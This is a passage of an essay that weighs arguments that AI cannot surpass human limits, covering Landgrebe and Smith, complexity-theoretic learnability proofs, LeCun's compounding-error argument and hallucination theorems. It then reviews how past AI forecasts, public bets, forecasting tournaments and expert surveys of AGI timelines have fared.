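Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They argue that nobody has a model, exact or approximate, of how even a parrot handles a new situation. But nobody wrote down equations for conversation before training language models on it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these models capture part of a complex system, such as most of syntax. The dispute is then whether a partial model can be good enough, and mathematics alone doesn't settle that.

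Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly against two supposed proofs that AGI is possible. The first relies on a principle in physics that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They point out that this is a conjecture, and that applying it would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. The second relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. The theorem doesn't show that training would find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function.

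Landgrebe and Smith also distrust test scores, because questions and answers leak into training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, partly because several models could reproduce some of its solutions from memory. Models that scored above 70% on that test got about 23% on a newer one with unpublished code, though the newer tasks were also longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't prove the ability is missing.

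They do make a testable prediction, that models will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, since almost any message of a few dozen words is a new sequence and models answer such messages constantly. If they mean new kinds of problem, the evidence is more mixed, but models that reason before answering have done well on newly written questions about what other people believe.

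The argument makes it very unlikely that anyone will copy a particular brain exactly or predict far in advance what a person will say. It has no bearing on storing conversations or replying quickly, but it may limit what developers can promise about reliability. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader, suggests that complexity may rule out formal safety guarantees for AI rather than AI itself. Developers would then have to judge a system's reliability by its record, as employers do with people.

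### Learning human behaviour from examples

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that the mind may be a kind of computation. It argues that learning to imitate the mind from data would take impossibly long.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

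Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in at most n bits, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of doing something human-like by picking a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and can shrink as the descriptions get longer, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. Dr. Ingenia therefore only has to beat chance by a little, and she doesn't have to succeed every time.

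The proof that she can't do this efficiently is by contradiction:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone gets examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either a small, efficient program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. On the standard assumptions of computer science, the time that any general method needs grows explosively with the size of the problem.
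3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could train it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it kept failing, there is almost certainly none.
4. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so her fast learning method can't exist.

No training set could include more than a tiny fraction of the conversations people could have. If two people exchange 900 words, which takes about six minutes, and have only two options for each word, they could have 2⁹⁰⁰ different conversations, or about 10²⁷¹. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

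van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a serious flaw in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but in the proof it trains on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could follow almost any pattern. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on those examples. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

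Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics would be the same if the data were photographs and labels instead of situations and behaviour. Yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet's photographs well in 2012.

The number of possible conversations doesn't prove that a machine can't learn human behaviour. A grid of 30 by 30 black or white pixels has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible patterns, the same number as the conversations above. A program can still learn to tell mostly white grids from mostly black ones after seeing a tiny share of them, because a simple rule covers them all. Human behaviour is more complicated, but it also has a lot of structure. For example, people follow grammar when they speak and rules when they play chess. Engineers can also build a network so that it finds certain kinds of structure easily, as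 they did with the networks that learned ImageNet.

One might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, someone could scramble messages using a procedure whose results look random to anyone without the key. But people have too little working memory to do much of this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, a record of the intermediate steps could make the procedure easier to learn. Small talk, advice and comfort don't obviously involve anything similar.

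Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A proof either way would need a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has.

The theorem is also hard to reconcile with experience because its bar is low. Language models usually give sensible replies, even in conversations of several thousand words, whereas a random string of words is almost never a sensible reply. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with length, so success at any particular length can't refute it. Even so, finding faults in a model through rigorous tests falls far short of showing that it barely beats chance.

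The theorem rules out an efficient method that can learn any pattern a small program could produce. People can't do that either. If they could, they would be able to break good ciphers by looking at examples. The theorem does not apply to how much a system can store or how fast it can reply. It would limit reliability only if someone proved that ordinary conversation contains unlearnable patterns of this kind.

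### Errors that compound

In talks in 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models that write one token after another are bound to drift away from correct answers. His argument has four steps:

1. Each token has some chance, e, of taking the reply outside the set of acceptable replies.
2. That chance is the same for every token and independent of the others.
3. A reply that has gone wrong cannot recover.
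4. The chance that a reply of n tokens contains no error is therefore (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The numbers look bad for any but the smallest error rates:

| Errors per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With one error per thousand tokens, a model would get through only 37% of 1,000-token replies without a mistake.

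The assumption that errors are independent makes a large difference. Suppose a model still averages one error per thousand tokens, but its errors cluster in the 5% of replies where it misunderstands the question, with twenty errors in each. Then 95% of its replies are free of errors instead of 37%. Errors also needn't increase with length. If a reply depends on ten difficult decisions and the model gets each right 99% of the time, its chance of success is about 90%, whether it explains them in 500 tokens or 5,000.

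METR's results with software tasks don't fit a constant error rate either. If an AI agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the tasks it completes 50% of the time would be 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. METR's figures give ratios of 4 to 10. Some of the gap may come from the shape of the curve that METR fits, but the gap suggests that an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task as well as its length.

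The assumption that errors are permanent fails whenever a system can check its work. If it catches and fixes a share c of its errors before anyone sees them, the chance of a clean reply becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If a model makes an average of one error per thousand tokens, catching 90% of the errors raises the chance of an error-free 1,000-token answer from 37% to 90%, and catching 99% raises it to 99%. Models that reason before answering can do some of this checking, but they may miss mistakes or "correct" something that was right. Checking also takes time, so a voice assistant can do less of it than a system that answers by email.

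LeCun's argument describes a real weakness, since models often fail to recover from an early wrong guess when users give a request in pieces. But recovery is possible. People say about 16,000 words a day. By LeCun's formula, if they made even one irreparable slip per thousand words, almost nobody could get through a day's conversation. They manage because they notice misunderstandings and correct them.

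The formula therefore rules out unlimited error-free output from a system that has a fixed error rate and never corrects itself, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate. When errors are rare, halving the rate roughly doubles the length of reply a system can produce with the same reliability. The argument bears directly on only one of the three human limits, reliability, where it is a good reason to work on error correction.

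### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. The proof uses a technique called diagonalisation, which starts with a numbered list of all possible models and a numbered list of questions. It then constructs a world where the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question in that world. A longer version of the proof makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

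This proof is valid, but it shows very little about real conversation. The truth in its invented world depends on what the models answer, unlike real facts such as the capital of France. The proof also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong, and infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of an infinite list of questions. Under its definition, any answer that differs from the correct one is a hallucination, including "I don't know". If human thought is a kind of computation, the same proof applies to people.

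Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's proof, also from 2024, is more informative because it predicts a rate of error:

1. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about them.
2. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. (This is a statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed.)
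3. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, must give unseen facts about that much probability.
4. The model can't tell the true unseen facts from the false ones, and far more of the plausible candidates are false. It will therefore produce falsehoods at about the rate in step 2.

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, such a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Better training on the same text wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the missing facts.

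However, a model doesn't have to answer every question, as Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues themselves pointed out in 2025. A system that answers only from checked facts, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood. It would be less useful than a chatbot, but it shows that hallucination is avoidable. The theorem applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text, and further training can teach them to decline to answer.

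"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering, so it should decline. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%. Testers can set a higher threshold for medical advice than for trivia.

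This only works if a model can tell how sure it should be. Some models in 2026 have low hallucination rates, which is evidence that they can learn this to a useful degree, though they still sometimes state falsehoods. A model can also look a fact up. If it searches for a stranger's birthday and finds the right person, it doesn't matter how often the birthday appeared in training.

Together the two proofs rule out a model that answers every possible question and is always right, a standard no person meets either. The proofs concern reliability and how many facts a model can hold in its weights. They don't apply to speed or to external memory, where a system can store a birthday after hearing it once.

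### Would more intelligence help in an unpredictable world?

A weaker claim is that AI may surpass people but gain little from it, because much of the world is unpredictable. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala summarises the argument that small errors in a forecast grow over time, and that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements or computing power. For example, if a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

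Sotala accepts that there are such limits but replies that people may be far below them. People are poor at spotting lies and guessing one another's thoughts, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Some of what they miss, though nobody knows how much, may not show in anybody's words or face, in which case no machine could detect it either.

Unpredictability hardly affects memory or response time, because a system doesn't need to foresee anything to recall last month's conversation or reply within a fifth of a second. It matters more for advice about whether to take a job or leave a marriage, since even a perfect listener couldn't know how things would turn out. But good conversation depends largely on reacting well to what the other person has just said, and a listener who isn't sure what someone means can ask.

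Practice with feedback also matters. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that experts perform well in some professions, including chess and livestock judging, and badly in others, including counselling, clinical psychology and staff selection. Sotala attributes much of the difference to feedback, which is quick and clear in some jobs and scarce in others. An AI system that talked to millions of people could learn from far more outcomes than any counsellor sees, if its users agreed to report them. Shanteau also lists weather forecasters among the good performers, even though the weather is a standard example of a complex system.

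## How have forecasters judged claims of limits?

No proof settles what machine learning can achieve, so past predictions are the next best guide. Since the 1960s, critics have named things they say computers will never do, and enthusiasts have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for even longer. Enough time has passed to check many of these claims.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, worked out a method for judging claims about AI's limits. They first turn a claim into a statement that events could prove wrong. The philosopher John Lucas, for example, argued in 1961 that machines can't match the human mind, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements about itself unprovable. His argument sets no limit on what a machine could do in practice, so Armstrong and colleagues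 replace it with the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

Forecasters then look for hidden assumptions. Lucas, for example, assumed that a real program would behave more like a perfect logician than like a person. Finally, they compare the prediction with the evidence. If there isn't any yet, they ask whether the predictor gets the quick feedback that good judgment depends on. People who predict when AI will arrive get almost no feedback of this kind.

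### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He had no background in AI and compared its researchers to alchemists, but Armstrong and colleagues consider much of his paper astonishingly accurate. Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that good chess programs were still a long way off. He had noticed a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He was also right about what caused the difficulties. Human language is ambiguous, people rely on context to interpret it, and they recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, and the programs of 1965 could handle very little of this.

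Dreyfus mistook these weaknesses for a lasting limit. He suggested that computers might already be close to the boundary of their abilities, that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that they would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. By 2014, digital computers had beaten the best humans at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Language models now handle ambiguity and context well enough to pass for human in short chats. Rapaport's objection to Landgrebe and Smith also applies to Dreyfus, who concluded that because no known method could do something, no such method ever would.

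Armstrong and colleagues also derive a prediction from John Searle's 1980 argument that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. If he was right, and if understanding makes it easier to behave as if one understands, then a team building an AI out of brain-like parts should be more likely to pass the Turing test with it than a team using ordinary computers. In 2014 it was too early to tell whether this prediction was correct. The language models that have since passed short versions of the test all run on digital chips, although their neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain.

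### Predictions that were too optimistic

The optimists of the period made worse forecasts than Dreyfus. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on AI. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. All of these proved far harder than they expected. Yet the four were leading experts, some had built early computers, and their plan was careful and detailed. In 1965, people would have had good reason to trust them over Dreyfus.

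Turing expected in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool 30% of interrogators. Programs did this convincingly only in the 2020s. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the dates showed no sign of converging over time. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else.

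The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better with the predictions for 2009 that he published in 1999. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, with two years' grace. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the statements were very specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's view of his own record, since reviews he had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. They concluded that his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his personal judgment.

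Some later forecasts failed because they treated doing a job as passing a single test. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years, but hospitals still train them ten years later.

### Forty limitations of deep learning

In 2019 and early 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's language models. The experts included computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. She asked what might stop the method from matching average adults on the mental skills people need for work, and they named 40 limitations. She chose the experts for the variety of their views, so the list doesn't show how common each doubt was.

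Cremer traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts?
- Does their success on new test data show that they can generalise widely?
- Can they build models of cause and effect, and do they need to?
- Will the ability to plan emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Do they have to learn by acting in the real world?

Optimists thought more data and computing power might be enough, while pessimists thought essential ideas were still missing. One pessimist compared faith in scaling to a religion.

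The interviews ended just before OpenAI released GPT-3, so the list is a good record of what looked difficult before large language models. One limitation was grammar, the ability to build and analyse sentences according to rules. AI has since overcome it. Even Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have captured most of syntax, and ChatGPT 5.2 handled colloquial Finnish competently.

Another was reading comprehension, including the ability to follow themes and relationships through a long text. The best systems now correctly answer more than 90% of detailed questions about a chat history as long as a novel. The experts' doubts about flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it where it applies, have partly held up. External memory stores conversations almost perfectly, but assistants often fail to identify when an old remark is relevant. Continual learning, also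 on the list, remains unsolved for general-purpose models.

The question about acting in the real world is most relevant to social understanding, because people learn to handle one another partly by trying things and seeing how others react. Models trained mainly on text have still matched people on written tests of false beliefs, hints and irony, so they evidently needed less first-hand experience for this than a pessimist might have expected. But in tests of systems from 2025 or earlier, listeners could usually tell AI voices from real ones.

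### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for probabilities, which Cremer deliberately didn't do. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

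Four of the questions were about AI tests. Three covered MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
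|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about 3 chances in 100,000 of all four happening. But the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them, so the superforecasters made something closer to one big mistake than four. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), some experts see the forecasts of 2022 to 2026 as a single run of bad luck and expect the errors to even out. Others think AI is an unusual field, where the superforecasters' habit of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly works less well than trusting a big idea such as scaling.

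The participants were too optimistic about the climate, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The people who did well on these questions also didn't share a particular view of long-term risks. The results therefore give little help in deciding whose forecast for 2050 to believe.

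Experts have continued to underestimate how well AI will do on some tests. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel predicted in late 2025 how AI would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them.

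Forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one clear exception, a cybersecurity test called Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Many respondents apparently based their forecasts on the test's difficulty rather than the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking.

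### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that take hard work from those that need new ideas. Managers can often predict how long hard work will take, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Their example of an unpredictable problem is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They warned that if building human-level AI was as hard as that, predictions of when it would arrive would be much less reliable.

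The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In Tetlock and Karger (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the seven by 2040. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

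Claude's part in the proof meets the panel's condition of substantial help and came about fourteen years before the deadline. The 60% forecast therefore favored the correct outcome. Forecasts over a shorter period did worse. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but this forecast underestimated AI, as most of the other mistaken ones did.

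Whether a result counts as a success depends on how the question defines it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast, from 17 forecasters, was December 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not clearly meet that standard. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

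### Three public bets

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and each staked $10,000. Under the rules they agreed in advance, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the people. Jones and Bergen's games don't settle the bet because the longest lasted only fifteen minutes.

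Critics said that image generators didn't understand how the parts of a scene fit together. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader that the best generator would be able to draw complex scenes correctly within three years. To win, it had to get at least three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, right in every detail in at least one of ten attempts. Alexander declared victory after three months, then backed down when readers disputed whether the images were right. In 2025, images from ChatGPT met the terms.

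At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, and the bet is still open. The tasks include following a new film and knowing when to laugh, writing biographies without making anything up, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. AI must do at least one of those three for Brundage to win. Most people could never do any of them, so Marcus could win even if AI had passed the typical adult on everything else.

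### Can AI beat trained forecasters?

In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an unusually specific claim of limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect few real-world mental tasks to be like chess, where machines far outperform people. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They give no date, and they concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

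The main evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half concern data such as share prices. It scores forecasts with a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.04. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty because people and AI systems didn't all answer the same questions.

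In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by accuracy. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Parity falls short of beating the benchmark, but progress seems to have been faster than most of them expected.

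Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single session in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and revise them. Many of the questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, since one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices available to it. It prefers a test by the Financial Times on American interest-rate decisions, in which AI only matched the market. Superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a cut when the market put the probability in the low 90s. But a forecast of 92% for something that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so a single case is weak evidence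 that superforecasters do better than the market.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the suspicion that forecasters copy market prices. ForecastBench shows participants an earlier market price for each market question, which they could simply submit as their forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

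According to Dominus's analysis, most of the AI systems added nothing to the information in the market prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the market. Cassi finished 5.7 points above the score for copying the prices and the superforecasters 4.7 points above it, but the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions. This is decent evidence that the best AI matches a group of superforecasters in this format, but very weak evidence that it is better.

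AI won more clearly in a live competition, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with questions on politics, business and world events. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer edition. A bot won on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and luck plays a large part in a tournament of about fifty questions.

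*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) revises its writer's argument from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The writer, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, now thinks they are close, partly because speed can make up for weaker judgment. An AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

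None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim was about geopolitics and especially about teams with tools. A fair test would let both such a team and the AI discuss and update their forecasts. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting if those people worked without AI. That date has passed, and supporters could cite the Metaculus Cup, and sceptics the frozen human scores.

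AI could clearly exceed people at forecasting and still be wrong about a great deal, if Scott Alexander's rough estimates are right. His Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Alexander thinks AI will probably go well beyond the best humans anyway. But he estimates that for events that a market priced at 50% and that then happened, even the best possible AI forecaster would have raised the probability to an average of only somewhere between 54% and 62%.

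The prediction about persuasion remains almost untested. Most experiments ask people for their opinions, which they lose nothing by changing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even when researchers asked people to give up a £20 bonus, the money went to charity, and people often donate to charity anyway. A real test would be to try to convince people to do themselves serious harm, which no researcher could ethically do.

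### From test scores to behaviour

Developers can measure progress on a fixed test every week and train their models to do better, and forecasters can extrapolate from past scores. Both are hard to do for friendships or difficult conversations. Forecasters in the tournament did not have to estimate how often an assistant would give bad advice to someone in distress, and that question would still be hard to settle. The record therefore mostly covers abilities that are easy to score, where claims of limits would probably fail first.

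People who disagree about the long-term future of AI expect this gap to last for a while. Their joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), predicts that AI will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. It also predicts that, through at least 2029, AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks and remain unsuitable where near-perfect reliability is essential. Customer service results fit this so far. Agents score very high on the early text tests but much lower when they have to speak or find their way through messy documents.

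Sceptics have tended to underestimate what AI would eventually do, and optimists have tended to underestimate how long it would take. Dreyfus was right that the AI of 1965 couldn't handle ambiguous language, but he wrongly concluded that digital machines would never get much further. The Dartmouth group expected machines to learn to use language, which they did, more than sixty years later than the group predicted. A claim that AI will never do something specific, such as write grammatical sentences or draw a fox wearing lipstick, now deserves little trust unless it comes with a reason that earlier claims lacked. But 2050 is only 24 years away, less than half the Dartmouth group's error, so even someone who is sure that AI will become socially reliable can't be nearly as sure that it will happen by then.

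## What do forecasts say about 2050?

Few forecasters have predicted when AI will pass human limits on memory, speed or social reliability. Most instead predict when it will match people at work in general. A few surveys have asked about particular conversational tasks, and some of the predicted dates have already passed.

### Dates for particular abilities

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. One was to handle a bank's phone calls as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more, and the researchers gave this an even chance of happening by about 2024. They also expected AI to transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person by about 2024, and to read a text aloud as convincingly as a voice actor by about 2025.

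Phone banking has taken AI longer than researchers expected. In March 2026, the best voice agent completed only about half of its customer-service tasks, even with clear audio. The same researchers expected AI to need until about 2059 to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, but it did so decades earlier. They got the order of difficulty backwards, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that treats conversation as easy.

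Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* praises the foresight of the 2016 panel but finds much less to praise in the 2022 repeat of the survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave nearly all the tasks, including phone banking, at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

The consulting firm McKinsey has forecast when technology will match human social skills. In 2017 it divided these skills into sensing (noticing what someone feels), reasoning (working out what the feeling means and how to respond) and output (responding appropriately in words, tone and body language). In 2023 it expected technology to match the typical person in these and other abilities by about 2030, and the top quarter of people before 2040. Some of the new dates were up to 40 years earlier than its 2017 forecasts.

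McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if its clients think the technology will arrive soon. A forecast that can move by up to four decades in six years is also a poor guide to 2050. Even if the dates are right, matching the top quarter of people is easier than matching the best, and performing well occasionally is easier than doing so reliably.

### An expert panel's forecast for AGI

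The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also puts the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system that

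- can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

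These answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), because the 50% chance by that date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which has an 80% chance.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057.

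The calculation is only approximate because it multiplies two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose the panel had three members:

| Member | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Cleo | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median member's forecast for 2050 is 27%. Multiplying can also give a figure that is too low. It would give exactly the right answer if the members who were most confident of AGI also expected it soonest. Real panels probably tend toward this pattern, so 40% is a reasonable estimate.

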